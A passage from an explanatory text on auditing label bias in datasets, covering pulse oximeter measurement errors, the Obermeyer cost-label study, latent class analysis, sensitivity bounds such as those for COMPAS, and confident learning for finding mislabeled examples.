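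One of Meta's cases shows why the representativity check should come before any correction. Expert reviewers had labeled about 42,000 of more than a million accounts on a messaging platform as scams or not, but those accounts came from a review queue full of suspicious ones. Scams made up 31.9% of the labeled accounts but, after weighting, an estimated 3.0% of accounts on the whole platform. The published figures are slightly altered for confidentiality. Meta considered three proxies, two of them language models, as replacements for the experts. One proxy's labels agreed strongly with the experts' on the labeled accounts, but after weighting, the three caught only 17%, 32% and 30% of scams, and Meta rejected them all.

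Prediction-powered inference without weights would not have fixed this, since it lowered one proxy's estimate only from 13.9% to 10.7%, still more than three times the weighted figure. A hospital's blood results resemble Meta's review queue because suspicion determined which cases entered each.

Even the 3.0% is uncertain, because a few patients carried very large weights. The software measures this with the *effective sample size*, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the 160 tested negatives in group B, it is 880² / (90 × 2² + 70 × 10²), or about 105. The large weights also make the estimate of hidden cases sensitive to a few test results. If doctors had found four hypoxemic patients among the 70 normal breathers instead of two, the estimate would have risen from 80 to 100.

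### When people assign the labels

Doctors and other human reviewers also produce many labels, and an auditor can compare these with a reference in the same way. But the comparison alone doesn't show why two groups have different error rates. Reviewers may demand stronger evidence for one group, or find its cases harder to judge.

Bakalar and colleagues separate the two explanations with *signal detection theory*, a model of decision-making from psychology. It assumes that a reviewer forms an impression of how strong the evidence is and says "yes" if the impression exceeds a threshold. The impressions follow one normal curve for truly negative cases and another, higher up, for truly positive ones. The distance between the curves is the *separation*, d′. If Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, the two error rates determine both numbers:

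threshold = Φ⁻¹(1 − false alarm rate)

d′ = threshold − Φ⁻¹(miss rate)

Suppose radiologists look for pneumonia on chest X-rays and later CT scans supply the reference. In one group of patients, the radiologists have a false alarm rate of 10% and a miss rate of 20%, so the threshold is 1.28 and d′ is 2.12. In another, the rates are 5% and 31.6%. There d′ is again 2.12, so the radiologists can tell sick from healthy equally well in both groups, but the threshold is 1.64, so they require more evidence in the second. If 20% of patients in each group have pneumonia, the model implies that radiologists call an X-ray positive once the chance of pneumonia reaches 29% in the first group and 46% in the second. Clearer instructions might fix the difference in thresholds. If d′ were lower in one group instead, changing the threshold would only trade misses for false alarms.

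Bakalar and colleagues note that the method gives wrong answers if the cases do not fit two normal curves, for instance if some are obvious and others ambiguous. An auditor also can't tell from a low d′ whether the cases are hard or the reviewers careless. The method is less useful for oximeters, because the reading and the cut-off are both recorded and the auditor does not have to infer them.

### Replacing SpO2 with SaO2 as a feature

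If a dataset has both SpO2 and SaO2 for every patient, researchers can test directly how the oximeter's errors affect a model. In *Evaluating the Impact of Pulse Oximetry Bias in Machine Learning*, Martins, Matos and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of models that were identical except that one received SpO2 as an input feature and the other received SaO2.

The data came from BOLD. As Matos, Struja and colleagues (2023) explain in *BOLD, a blood-gas and oximetry linked dataset*, the public version keeps only the first pair from each hospital stay, so that patients with many blood tests don't dominate. Martins and colleagues used every pair, 163,396 in total from 34,252 patients, which brought back some of the imbalance. Patients who died were about 18% of the patients but supplied 24% of the pairs.

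The models predicted three outcomes: death in the hospital, any respiratory SOFA points over the next 24 hours, and a rise of at least two points in the total SOFA score. Their other inputs included age, sex, vital signs, blood results and earlier SOFA scores. The researchers split the patients into ten parts and tested each model on the part left out of its training. They used logistic regression and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. XGBoost generally did better, and most of the published results are for XGBoost.

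When SpO2 was at least 3 points too high, the model using SaO2 predicted 63% of deaths and the model using SpO2 predicted 59%, a statistically significant difference. When SpO2 was too low, the model using SpO2 predicted a larger share of deaths.

The direction of these differences is almost guaranteed. If a model predicts higher risk when oxygen is low, giving it a higher oxygen value will lower the predicted risk, and it will flag fewer patients. The size of the differences is more informative. With a large error in one input, the model missed only about 4 more of every 100 deaths, probably because it had many other signs of illness as inputs. Its overall ability to rank patients by risk (AUC) barely changed.

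Black patients had more hidden hypoxemia than White patients (3.8% versus 2.8%), so Martins and colleagues expected the SpO2 models to do worse for them. They found no statistically significant difference for Black patients as a group. In her thesis, *A Data-Driven Framework for the Assessment and Mitigation of Clinical Measurement Disparities* (2024), Martins also compared the models on demographic parity and equalized odds, and again found no significant difference. Wrong labels can't explain the null result for deaths, because oximeters aren't used to record deaths.

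The effect would be hard to detect. Suppose oximeters read at least 3 points high in 25% of Black patients and 20% of White patients, and sensitivity falls by 4 points in those patients. Average sensitivity would then fall by 1.0 point for Black patients and 0.8 points for White patients, and the 0.2-point gap is too small for this study to find. BOLD also lacks data on skin tone, and recorded race is an imprecise proxy for it. The null result suggests that a biased SpO2 feature has little effect on the average Black patient in these tasks, but it does not show that the models are safe for patients with dark skin.

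For Asian patients, the F1 score (which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged patients who are truly positive) fell significantly, from 0.55 to 0.51. This drop may be due to chance, because there were only 605 Asian patients and the XGBoost results alone included 60 comparisons between racial groups.

Martins repeated the experiment with forehead thermometers and more accurate contact readings and found almost no significant differences. Of the 1,328 patients, 116 were Black, so the study could have missed a small or moderate effect.

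### Replacing SpO2 with SaO2 as the label

These experiments changed a feature, not the labels, so they don't measure how much harm biased labels do. A matching experiment for labels would use the same kind of data to train one model on labels from SpO2 and another on labels from SaO2, with the same patients, inputs and settings. Researchers would test both models against SaO2 in new patients and compare sensitivity by skin tone. Scoring both models against SpO2 as well would show what an ordinary fairness audit would have reported.

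Nobody appears to have published this experiment. BOLD contains the necessary measurements, but a comparison by race would be imprecise because only 129 Black patients in the version Martins and colleagues used had hidden hypoxemia.

Parikh and colleagues ran a similar experiment with two sets of breast tumor outlines for the same scans. They found that training a model on the less accurate set, which software had drawn, amplified the bias between age groups.

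*The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment on diagnoses, using 186,449 participants in UK Biobank, a British research project. The project tested all participants' blood when they joined, whether or not a doctor suspected anything, which removes selective verification. Among participants whose blood values were in the range for diabetes, 19% had no diagnosis or treatment on record. The figure was 32% for chronic kidney disease and 62% for anemia.

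Jeong and colleagues then trained models on the same inputs to find people with undiagnosed disease, using either the recorded diagnoses or the blood tests as labels. They counted the true cases among the 10% of undiagnosed people with the highest scores. Models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer cases than models trained on blood tests. The labels may not explain the whole difference, because the models trained on blood tests learned only from undiagnosed people, while those trained on diagnoses learned from everyone.

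The recorded labels were also biased between groups, missing anemia more often in White participants. Among people with anemia-range blood values, 64% of White participants and 43% of non-White participants had no record of the condition. An auditor should therefore measure the direction of label bias rather than assume that the labels are less accurate for the group that is usually disadvantaged.

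Some of the records that lack a diagnosis may be correct, because one blood test is not enough to make a diagnosis. Of the people with low hemoglobin who had no diagnosis by a repeat visit a few years later, only 26% still had a low value.

Jeong and colleagues also compared how well the anemia models predicted later diagnoses and how well they identified people whose hemoglobin was already low. The model that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at identifying people with low hemoglobin, but an auditor with only the diagnoses would have picked it.

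## Auditing without a reference measurement

Often an auditor has no better measurement to check the labels against. The patients may have left the hospital, the ward may have rarely drawn arterial blood, or the label may represent something no instrument measures directly, such as how ill a person is. The auditor cannot tell from the recorded labels alone whether a difference between groups is real or comes from a biased instrument. Telling them apart requires outside information, and using each kind of information requires an assumption.

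### An outcome that the instrument did not produce

The auditor can compare the groups' later outcomes among patients with the same recorded label. Suppose that in both of the example groups, 20% of hypoxemic patients and 2% of the others die in the hospital. Group A's 820 recorded negatives include 20 hypoxemic patients, so about 4 + 16 = 20 of the 820 die, or 2.4%. Group B's 880 include 80 hypoxemic patients, so about 16 + 16 = 32 of the 880 die, or 3.6%. The higher death rate in group B suggests that more of its patients with negative labels are ill.

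The gap is weak evidence, though. Group B's patients might be older or get worse care, which would produce the same gap with a perfect oximeter. The gap is also only 1.4 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance. The auditor cannot convert the gap into a miss rate without knowing the death rates of patients with and without hypoxemia.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had much stronger evidence of this kind in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). They studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The algorithm is supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its training label is the cost of each patient's care in the following year. The measuring instrument here is the billing system, which records less illness in people who get less care.

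The researchers had the scores, bills, diagnoses and test results of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. They compared patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically selected patients for the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anemia than White patients with the same scores.

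An audit against the recorded label, cost, would have found almost no racial bias. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059, so the score was close to calibrated by race. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a model that predicts cost accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are.

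Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models that differed only in the label they were trained to predict. The inputs excluded race. "Avoidable cost" means the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

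| Training label | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each model was best at finding what it was trained on, but only by a modest margin. Yet the Black share of the group nearly doubled depending on the label. A developer who compared the three labels only on accuracy would have had little reason to expect such a large difference.

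The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure, because it includes only diagnosed conditions. If Black patients see doctors less than white patients with the same illnesses, the count omits more of their conditions, and the real gap is larger than the one Obermeyer and colleagues found. The blood tests and blood pressure readings help because they show the severity of an illness without depending on a bill or a diagnosis code. An auditor should look for several outcomes recorded by different processes, because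 one bias is then unlikely to explain them all.

Sometimes an audit can use the patient's own report as the outcome. In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson and colleagues (2021) studied knee osteoarthritis, in which Black patients report more pain than White patients whose X-rays radiologists grade as equally severe. The usual explanation was that the extra pain came from outside the knee. The researchers trained a neural network to predict reported pain, rather than the radiologist's grade, from each patient's X-ray. The standard grades accounted for only 9% of the racial gap in pain, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%. Much of the pain therefore seems to have a cause that is visible on the X-ray but left out of the grading system.

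Reported pain is also subject to error, from sources such as mood and how people use a rating scale. A network might also recognize race from an X-ray and simply predict more pain for Black patients. An auditor who copies this design should check that the predictions also correlate with reported pain among patients of the same race.

### Counting equations and unknowns

If no single outcome is good enough, the auditor can combine several imperfect measurements. *Latent class analysis* treats the true state as a hidden category and estimates it from the pattern of agreement between tests. *A General Latent Class Model for Performance Evaluation of Diagnostic Tests* calls it the most widely used alternative when there is no definitive test, or when that test is too invasive, risky or expensive to give to everyone.

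The method can work only if the test results give at least as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. One test in one population gives a single number, the share of positive results, which depends on three unknowns: the prevalence, the miss rate and the false alarm rate. Two tests give four possible combinations of results, whose shares must add up to 100%, so only three of the shares are independent. There are now five unknowns, because each test has its own miss rate and false alarm rate.

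Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, got enough data to estimate the error rates by giving both tests to a second population. This doubles the data from three independent numbers to six. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, the second population adds only one unknown, its prevalence.

| Design | Independent numbers in the data | Unknowns |
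|---|---|---|
| One test, one population | 1 | 3 |
| Two tests, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Two tests, two populations, same error rates in both | 6 | 6 |
| Two tests, two populations, different error rates | 6 | 10 |
| Three tests, one population | 7 | 7 |

Each number in the data supplies one equation. For example, the share of patients who test positive on both tests is

prevalence × (1 − first miss rate) × (1 − second miss rate) + (1 − prevalence) × first false alarm rate × second false alarm rate

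The solution requires three conditions, which *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists:

1. The prevalence differs between the populations. Otherwise the second population only repeats the first one's equations.
2. Each test has the same error rates in both populations.
3. The tests err independently. Among patients who truly have the condition, a miss by one test must not make a miss by the other more likely, and the same goes for false alarms among patients who do not have it. This is called *conditional independence*, and it is what allows the equation to multiply the error rates.

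Even then, the equations have two solutions. The second swaps the sick and the healthy, which makes an accurate test look worse than guessing. The auditor has to rule it out by assuming that the tests are better than guessing.

Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, given to 555 people in a US school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. They estimated that 3% of the school district group and 72% of the sanatorium group had the disease, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 sanatorium patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory culture had confirmed, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. These rates are close to the estimates, so the method worked well there.

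An audit for label bias cannot simply use patients with light skin and patients with dark skin as its two populations. The second condition would then assume that the oximeter misses equally often in both groups, which is what the audit is meant to test. The auditor could instead analyze each skin-tone group separately and split it by ward, for instance into intensive care and general patients. But oximeters are less accurate when circulation is poor, so their error rates probably differ between those wards too.

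Using three tests avoids the problem, because each group then supplies enough equations by itself. But it is hard to find three tests of blood oxygen whose errors are independent.

The method also needs a lot of data. In *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, a simulation for a cattle tuberculosis test, estimating a sensitivity of 70% to within about 5 points took 50,000 samples from two populations. With a perfect reference test, about 320 infected animals would be enough, although finding that many could take thousands of tests.

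### Two devices with the same flaw

Hui and Walter considered it reasonable to assume that two tests err independently when they have "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. Two pulse oximeters do not meet this condition, because if one misses a patient's low oxygen, the other is likely to miss it too.

Group B shows how badly this can go wrong. It has 1,000 patients, 200 of them hypoxemic, and each of two oximeters misses 40% of those 200. The auditor knows that neither oximeter raises false alarms. With both false-alarm rates known, two tests in one population are enough to estimate the miss rates. Every patient the second oximeter flags is hypoxemic, so the auditor can estimate the first one's miss rate as the share of those patients it missed.

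| Group B | Independent misses | Mostly shared misses | Identical misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both oximeters positive | 72 | 100 | 120 |
| Only the first positive | 48 | 20 | 0 |
| Only the second positive | 48 | 20 | 0 |
| Both negative | 832 | 860 | 880 |
| Estimated miss rate | 40% | 17% | 0% |
| Estimated hypoxemic patients | 200 | 144 | 120 |

If the misses are independent, the first oximeter flags 72 of the 120 patients flagged by the second, or 60%, and the estimated miss rate of 40% is correct. If the misses are identical, the devices never disagree, and the auditor concludes that both are perfect. The equations fit the data exactly in all three columns, so a good fit doesn't show that the estimate is correct.

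Adding an accurate third test does not fix the analysis. Suppose it correctly identifies all 200 hypoxemic patients, while the two oximeters miss the same 80. The only solution with independent errors treats both oximeters as correct and the third test's 80 additional detections as false alarms.

Even tests that work in unrelated ways can miss the same cases, because some cases are hard for every test. Suppose 100 of the 200 hypoxemic patients are severely ill and each device misses 10% of them, while the other 100 are borderline and each device misses 70%. Each device then catches 120 patients, so its overall miss rate is still 40%. If the devices err independently within each group, both catch 81 of the severe cases and 9 of the borderline ones, or 90 in total. Since 90 is 75% of the 120 that each device catches, the estimated miss rate is 25%.

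An auditor can relax the independence condition by adding an unknown for each pair of tests that might err together. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* does this with four tests for a disease of sheep and goats, two of which measure the same biological process. Four tests give 15 independent numbers and have nine basic unknowns, so a few more unknowns can be added, but none can be added with only two oximeters.

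### Modeling what several proxies have in common

The same idea applies to measurements that are not yes-or-no, such as cost, blood pressure and the number of diagnoses. In *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (2020), Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues used the synthetic version of the hospital's records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They treated health as a hidden quantity that influences eight recorded proxies, including total cost, avoidable cost, chronic conditions and several test results. They predicted this quantity from the patient's characteristics in the previous year and used the prediction as the risk score.

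The researchers first tried a common fairness correction on the cost label alone. The model used race during training, then treated everyone as the same race when it made predictions. Black patients still had more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score. When they used the hidden health variable instead of cost, most of that difference disappeared.

The improvement is partly due to how it was measured, because the number of chronic conditions was both one of the eight proxies and the standard for judging the result. The independence assumption is also doubtful. For example, avoidable cost is part of total cost, so an error in one will often be an error in the other.

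Boeschoten and colleagues then allowed one proxy to differ between White and Black patients with the same underlying health. They estimated that health care cost 21.9% more for White patients. When they repeated this for the other proxies, avoidable cost and the kidney test differed little between the groups, but the number of chronic conditions differed considerably. (The paper's text and the note to its table disagree about which group the positive values favor.)

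These estimates depend on which proxies the auditor trusts. At least one proxy must have the same relationship to the condition being measured in both groups. Otherwise, the auditor could not distinguish a sicker group from one whose measurements all ran high. For blood oxygen, an auditor might assume that a given oxygen level affects breathing rate equally in patients with light and dark skin, which is plausible but would itself need checking.

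*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) makes such assumptions explicit. A Bayesian model starts from a *prior*, a range of plausible values for each unknown, and narrows it with data. In a model of biased labels, the estimates of some unknowns will mostly reflect the prior, however many patients the dataset contains, because the data cannot narrow their ranges.

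Their main example is diabetes in a US health survey. The recorded label is whether a doctor has ever diagnosed the person, and 29% of uninsured people with diabetes have no diagnosis, compared with 16% of insured people. The model has three parts:

1. Each person has a hidden severity, which depends on characteristics such as age and weight. Anyone whose severity is above zero has diabetes.
2. A doctor diagnoses the disease only if the severity also passes a second, higher threshold.
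3. That threshold is higher for uninsured people, who need worse symptoms before a doctor finds the disease.

The researchers could not infer the thresholds from the diagnoses, so they set them using the published figures of 29% and 16%. The survey also included blood sugar tests, which the researchers held back to check the result. Ordinary models trained on the diagnoses underestimated the risk of diabetes. Adding insurance status as an input made them worse, because they learned that uninsured people have fewer diagnoses. The model with thresholds came close to one trained on the blood tests.

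This structure suits an oximeter better than assuming random label errors, because it puts most of the missed cases among borderline patients. An auditor could replace the insurance threshold with an upward shift in the readings from patients with darker skin, and then run the model with the smallest and largest shifts that Martin and colleagues found, 0.6 and 1.5 points, to see how much the conclusions change.

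The success with diabetes depended on good outside figures, which came from blood tests. When Mikhaeil and colleagues deliberately gave the model wrong values in a simulation of crime and arrests, its predictions became less accurate. If the wrong value was for the link between a neighborhood's policing and its actual crime, the errors again varied systematically by neighborhood.

### Known cases and known base rates

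Less information may be enough if label errors are random within each group. The share of patients with a positive label then follows the same formula as the learned risk:

recorded share = false alarm rate + (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate) × true share

This is a straight line whose two unknowns are the error rates, so knowing the true share at two points on it is enough to find both. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) calls such knowledge an *anchor assumption* and describes three kinds.

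| Anchor | What the auditor must know | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Some patients certainly do not have the condition | Any positive labels among them are false alarms, which gives the false alarm rate |
| Maximum | Some patients certainly have the condition | Any negative labels among them are misses, which gives the miss rate |
| Base rate | How common the condition is in the whole group | One equation that links the two error rates |

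Any two of the minimum, the maximum and the base rate are enough. Using the minimum and maximum together is the mutual irreducibility condition, which gives too low a miss rate for oximeters. Using a base rate with a minimum anchor looks more promising.

Suppose the oximeter records 16% of group B as hypoxemic, a study of similar patients puts the true figure at 20%, and 5% of patients who are certainly well oxygenated are labeled hypoxemic. Then 0.16 = 0.05 + (0.95 − miss rate) × 0.20, which gives a miss rate of 40%.

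The estimated miss rate is sensitive to both anchors. Using a base rate of 18% instead of 20% lowers the estimate from the correct 40% to 34%. The minimum anchor can cause a larger error. An oximeter's false alarms, like its misses, cluster near the cut-off, so there may be almost none among patients with plenty of oxygen. If the auditor finds no false alarms among those patients and assumes the same is true of everyone, the estimate drops to 20%.

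A base rate must also come from the group it is applied to, because groups may really differ. For example, Black and White patients may differ in body temperature.

Treatment is a further complication. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) point out that a decision can change both the true outcome and its recorded proxy. Enrolling a patient in a care program, for example, may improve the patient's health while raising costs. When Guerdan and colleagues reanalyzed the cost label as a stand-in for medical need, they found very different error rates in the two sets of patients:

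| | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Not enrolled in the program | 37% | 39% |
| Enrolled | 64% | 13% |

The difference probably arises because enrolled patients are supervised more closely, which generates bills. They therefore recommend estimating error rates separately for treated and untreated patients. The same advice applies to a label such as "SpO2 fell below 92% within the hour", because giving a patient oxygen makes a positive label less likely.

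Their own simulation is a reason for caution. With 60,000 cases and the correct error rates, their method for training on wrong labels was 73% to 75% accurate, close to the 77% of a model trained on the true outcomes. When the error rates were instead estimated from minimum and maximum anchors, accuracy fell to between 65% and 69%, even though both anchor assumptions were exactly true. In two of the five settings, a model that allowed for treatment but ignored the label errors did better.

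### Bounding the answer

An auditor who cannot defend any of these assumptions can still work out how wrong a fairness metric might be. This is a *sensitivity analysis*. Fogliato and colleagues developed one for labels that contain misses but no false alarms. For a medical audit, it has four steps:

1. In each group, count how many recorded positives and recorded negatives the model flags.
2. Assume a number of hidden cases, meaning truly positive patients with a negative label.
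3. Suppose that the model flagged as many of the hidden cases as possible, then as few as possible, and calculate the metric each time.
4. Repeat this for other numbers of hidden cases, and find the smallest number that could overturn the audit's conclusion.

The fair model from the earlier example flags 80% of hypoxemic patients and 10% of the others in both groups. In group B, the auditor sees that it flags 96 of the 120 recorded positives and 144 of the 880 recorded negatives. Suppose the auditor correctly assumes that 80 of the recorded negatives are hidden cases. Group B then has 200 hypoxemic patients and 800 others.

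| Group B, with 80 hidden cases | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model flagged all 80 | 176 / 200 = 88% | 64 / 800 = 8% |
| The model flagged none of them | 96 / 200 = 48% | 144 / 800 = 18% |
| What really happened: it flagged 64 | 160 / 200 = 80% | 80 / 800 = 10% |

In group A, with its 20 hidden cases, the same calculation gives a sensitivity of 72% to 82% and a false positive rate of 9.5% to 12%. The ranges for the two groups overlap, so the auditor cannot tell which group the model serves better. Reporting this uncertainty is more honest than reporting the recorded false positive rates of 11.7% and 16.4% as if the gap between them were real.

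The fourth step shows that 47 hidden cases in group B would be enough to erase that gap, if group A's labels were all correct and the model had flagged all 47. That would be a miss rate of 28%, well within the range that device studies have found on dark skin.

The bounds are much tighter for the model that copies its labels. It flags none of group B's recorded negatives, so it cannot have flagged any hidden cases. (The general formulas allow for the opposite extreme, in which the model flagged every hidden case, so the auditor has to check that it flagged at least as many recorded negatives as there are hidden cases.) Its sensitivity is exactly 120 / 200 = 60% with 80 hidden cases, and 75% with 40. The auditor doesn't know the number of hidden cases, but any at all would mean the model's true sensitivity is below its recorded 100%.

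Mild assumptions can narrow the bounds for the fair model too. It seems reasonable to assume that the model flags a hidden case at least as often as the average recorded negative (16.4%) and no more often than a recorded positive (80%). Group B's sensitivity then lies between 55% and 80%. The lower end is correct if the model flags hidden cases at the same rate as everyone else with a negative label, and the upper end is correct if the instrument's misses are random.

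Fogliato and colleagues applied their analysis to COMPAS, the risk score used in US courts. Its recorded false positive rate is higher for Black defendants than for White defendants, and its false negative rate is lower. Some defenders of the score attributed these gaps to a difference in how often the two groups reoffend, but the label is based on arrests, and police may catch a smaller share of White reoffenders.

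To simplify the analysis, the researchers treated the labels of Black defendants as correct and added hidden reoffenders only among White defendants. If these made up 12% of White defendants, the two groups would reoffend equally often. The disparities between the groups would then be larger than the recorded ones for most ways of dividing the hidden reoffenders between high and low scores.

Far fewer hidden cases would overturn the finding that COMPAS is calibrated by race. If 20 White defendants with a score of 8 out of 10 were hidden reoffenders, COMPAS would fail a standard statistical test that it passes on recorded arrests. If at most a tenth of the reoffenders at any score could be hidden, 30 would be enough. The bounds on AUC also widen quickly. The recorded value for White defendants is about 0.69, but the true value could be from 0.63 to 0.76 if 5% of them are hidden reoffenders,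 and from 0.51 to 0.84 if 12% are.

Hidden cases can also make a fair score look unfair. On sentencing data from Pennsylvania, a score that researchers built appeared to overestimate the risk of White offenders. The whole discrepancy could be explained if police had failed to arrest just 6.9% of the White offenders who reoffended.

Fawkes and colleagues generalized the method so that auditors do not have to derive new formulas for each metric and kind of error. The auditor draws a causal graph, whose arrows show what may influence the true state, the recorded label and the model's prediction, and sets a limit on the share of wrong labels. Each of these variables has only a few possible values, so they can depend on one another in only a finite number of ways. Software searches all combinations of these dependencies that fit the data to find the highest and lowest possible values of the metric.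 For COMPAS, the software reproduced the bounds that Fogliato and colleagues had derived by hand.

The software can also account for wrong labels and missing patients at the same time, which often occur together in hospital data. In a test on census income data, the researchers trained a model to satisfy equalized odds, then allowed up to 5% of the labels to be wrong and up to 5% of the population to be missing. In the worst case, the true gap between groups could then reach the metric's maximum, so the auditor needs further assumptions to get a useful answer.

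But a convenient assumption can produce a precise answer that is wrong. For example, removing the arrow from a person's characteristics to the label error assumes that errors are random, which leaves only one possible value for the false negative rate. Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions can make a sensitivity analysis "dangerously misleading", and advise starting with as few as possible before adding more.

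An oximeter would break the assumption that errors are random. In the earlier example where the fair model flags only 60% of the patients the oximeter missed, group B's recorded sensitivity is 93%, and an analysis that assumes random errors would give that as the true value. Without that assumption, and with 80 hidden cases, the range is 56% to 96%, which is wide but contains the correct figure of 80%.

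## Using the trained model to search for wrong labels

The methods so far estimate how many labels are wrong, but not which ones. An auditor who can afford only a few blood tests needs to choose which patients to test. A common approach is to train a model on the dataset and look for labels that differ from its predictions. If nearly all patients with fast breathing and blue lips are labeled "hypoxemic", a "not hypoxemic" label on such a patient is suspect.

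This search can work well when the wrong labels are scattered among many correct ones. It works much less well when an instrument errs the same way throughout a group, because the wrong labels in that group are no longer exceptions.

### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a popular version of the search:

1. Split the data into, say, four parts. Train a model on three of them and predict the labels of the fourth, then rotate until every example has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
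2. For each class, set a threshold equal to the average predicted probability of that class among the examples that carry its label.
3. Assign each example to a class if its predicted probability reaches that class's threshold. If it reaches more than one, take the most probable class. If it reaches none, leave the example out.
4. Count the examples for every combination of recorded label and assigned class. Those for which the two differ are the suspects.
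5. Scale the counts to match the number of examples with each label, which gives an estimate of how often each kind of error occurs.

Separate thresholds matter when one class is rare. Patients labeled "hypoxemic" might have an average predicted probability of hypoxemia of only 0.35, because the model seldom assigns a high probability to a rare class. If that average is the threshold, a "not hypoxemic" label is suspect when the patient's predicted probability of hypoxemia is 0.40, even though the model still gives "not hypoxemic" the higher probability.

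Northcutt and colleagues used the method on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and estimated that 645 pictures of missiles had the broader label "projectile". They also proved that the method finds every wrong label under certain conditions, including that the chance of an error depends only on the true class. In that case, every hypoxemic patient would be equally likely to get a wrong label. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) distinguishes this case from the more general one, in which the chance also depends on the example's features. Oximeter errors belong to the general case, since they depend on skin tone, circulation and how close the patient is to the cut-off.

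Even with scattered errors, the list of suspects is imperfect. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) points out that models tend to fit wrong labels during training, which weakens the search. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the suspects did not match the errors people recognized. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared many search methods on image and tabular data and found that none was best everywhere. The most reliable one averaged the model's predictions over all of training, including the early stage, before the model had memorized many of the wrong labels. The artificial errors in their benchmark depended only on the class, so the ranking may not hold for label bias.

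### One threshold for two unequal groups

Standard confident learning can point to the wrong group. In the running example, groups A and B each have 200 hypoxemic patients, and the instrument misses 10% of them in A and 40% in B, at random and without false alarms. With ideal inputs, which reveal each patient's group and true state, the model learns that the probability of a positive label is 0.90 for hypoxemic patients in A, 0.60 for those in B, and zero for everyone else. The threshold for "hypoxemic" is the average of these probabilities over the 180 patients with positive labels in A and the 120 in B, or 0.78.

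| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hypoxemic patients with a negative label | 20 | 80 |
| Their predicted probability | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Suspects found with a shared threshold of 0.78 | 20 | 0 |
| Suspects found with separate thresholds of 0.90 and 0.60 | 20 | 80 |

With the shared threshold, the auditor finds every wrong label in group A and none in group B, and may conclude that the instrument works better for B.

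Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2023) avoid this in *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* by training a separate model for each group and setting separate thresholds. They tested this on 10,000 artificial cases, in which 40% of the smaller group's positive cases had a negative label and 20% of the larger group's negative cases had a positive label. The standard method did worse than random selection at cleaning up the smaller group's missed positives, partly because it flagged many of that group's correct positive labels as errors. The separate models found a larger share of the wrong labels in both groups and made fewer mistakes.

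The simulation gave separate models an advantage because the inputs also predicted the true class differently in each group. But the method did well on real data too. In online posts about young adults and seniors, it found more of the wrong hate-speech labels than the standard method did, and both methods were right about a similar share of the labels they flagged. The method assumes that errors are random among cases with the same group and true class. Li and colleagues leave errors that depend on other factors to future work.

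### An audit of outlines in images

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* adapts confident learning to models that outline objects. Every pixel is labeled "inside" or "outside", and the method flags pixels where the model confidently predicts the opposite of the recorded label. The *label error rate* is the number of flagged pixels divided by the area inside the recorded outline, the model's outline or both. The researchers average it over the images in each group and compare the groups. A second metric is positive if the recorded outlines seem too large and negative if they seem too small.

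Their main test used CelebAMask-HQ, a set of 30,000 face images. The researchers shrank a chosen share of the women's outlines and left the men's alone. The label error rate for women was 3.1% with no outlines shrunk, 9.3% with a quarter shrunk, and 15.0% with half shrunk, while the men's rate stayed around 3%. The direction metric correctly showed that the women's outlines were too small. Making the model artificially overconfident or underconfident barely changed the results, because the thresholds moved with the probabilities.

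The signal weakened when most of the labels contained the error. The table compares the usual audit with a check of the model's outlines against the correct ones, which is possible only in an experiment.

| Share of women's outlines shrunk | Label error rate against recorded outlines, everyone | Label error rate against correct outlines, women |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 5.1% | 2.7% |
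| 50% | 7.6% | 7.0% |
| 75% | 6.2% | 15.4% |
| 100% | 3.1% | 18.4% |

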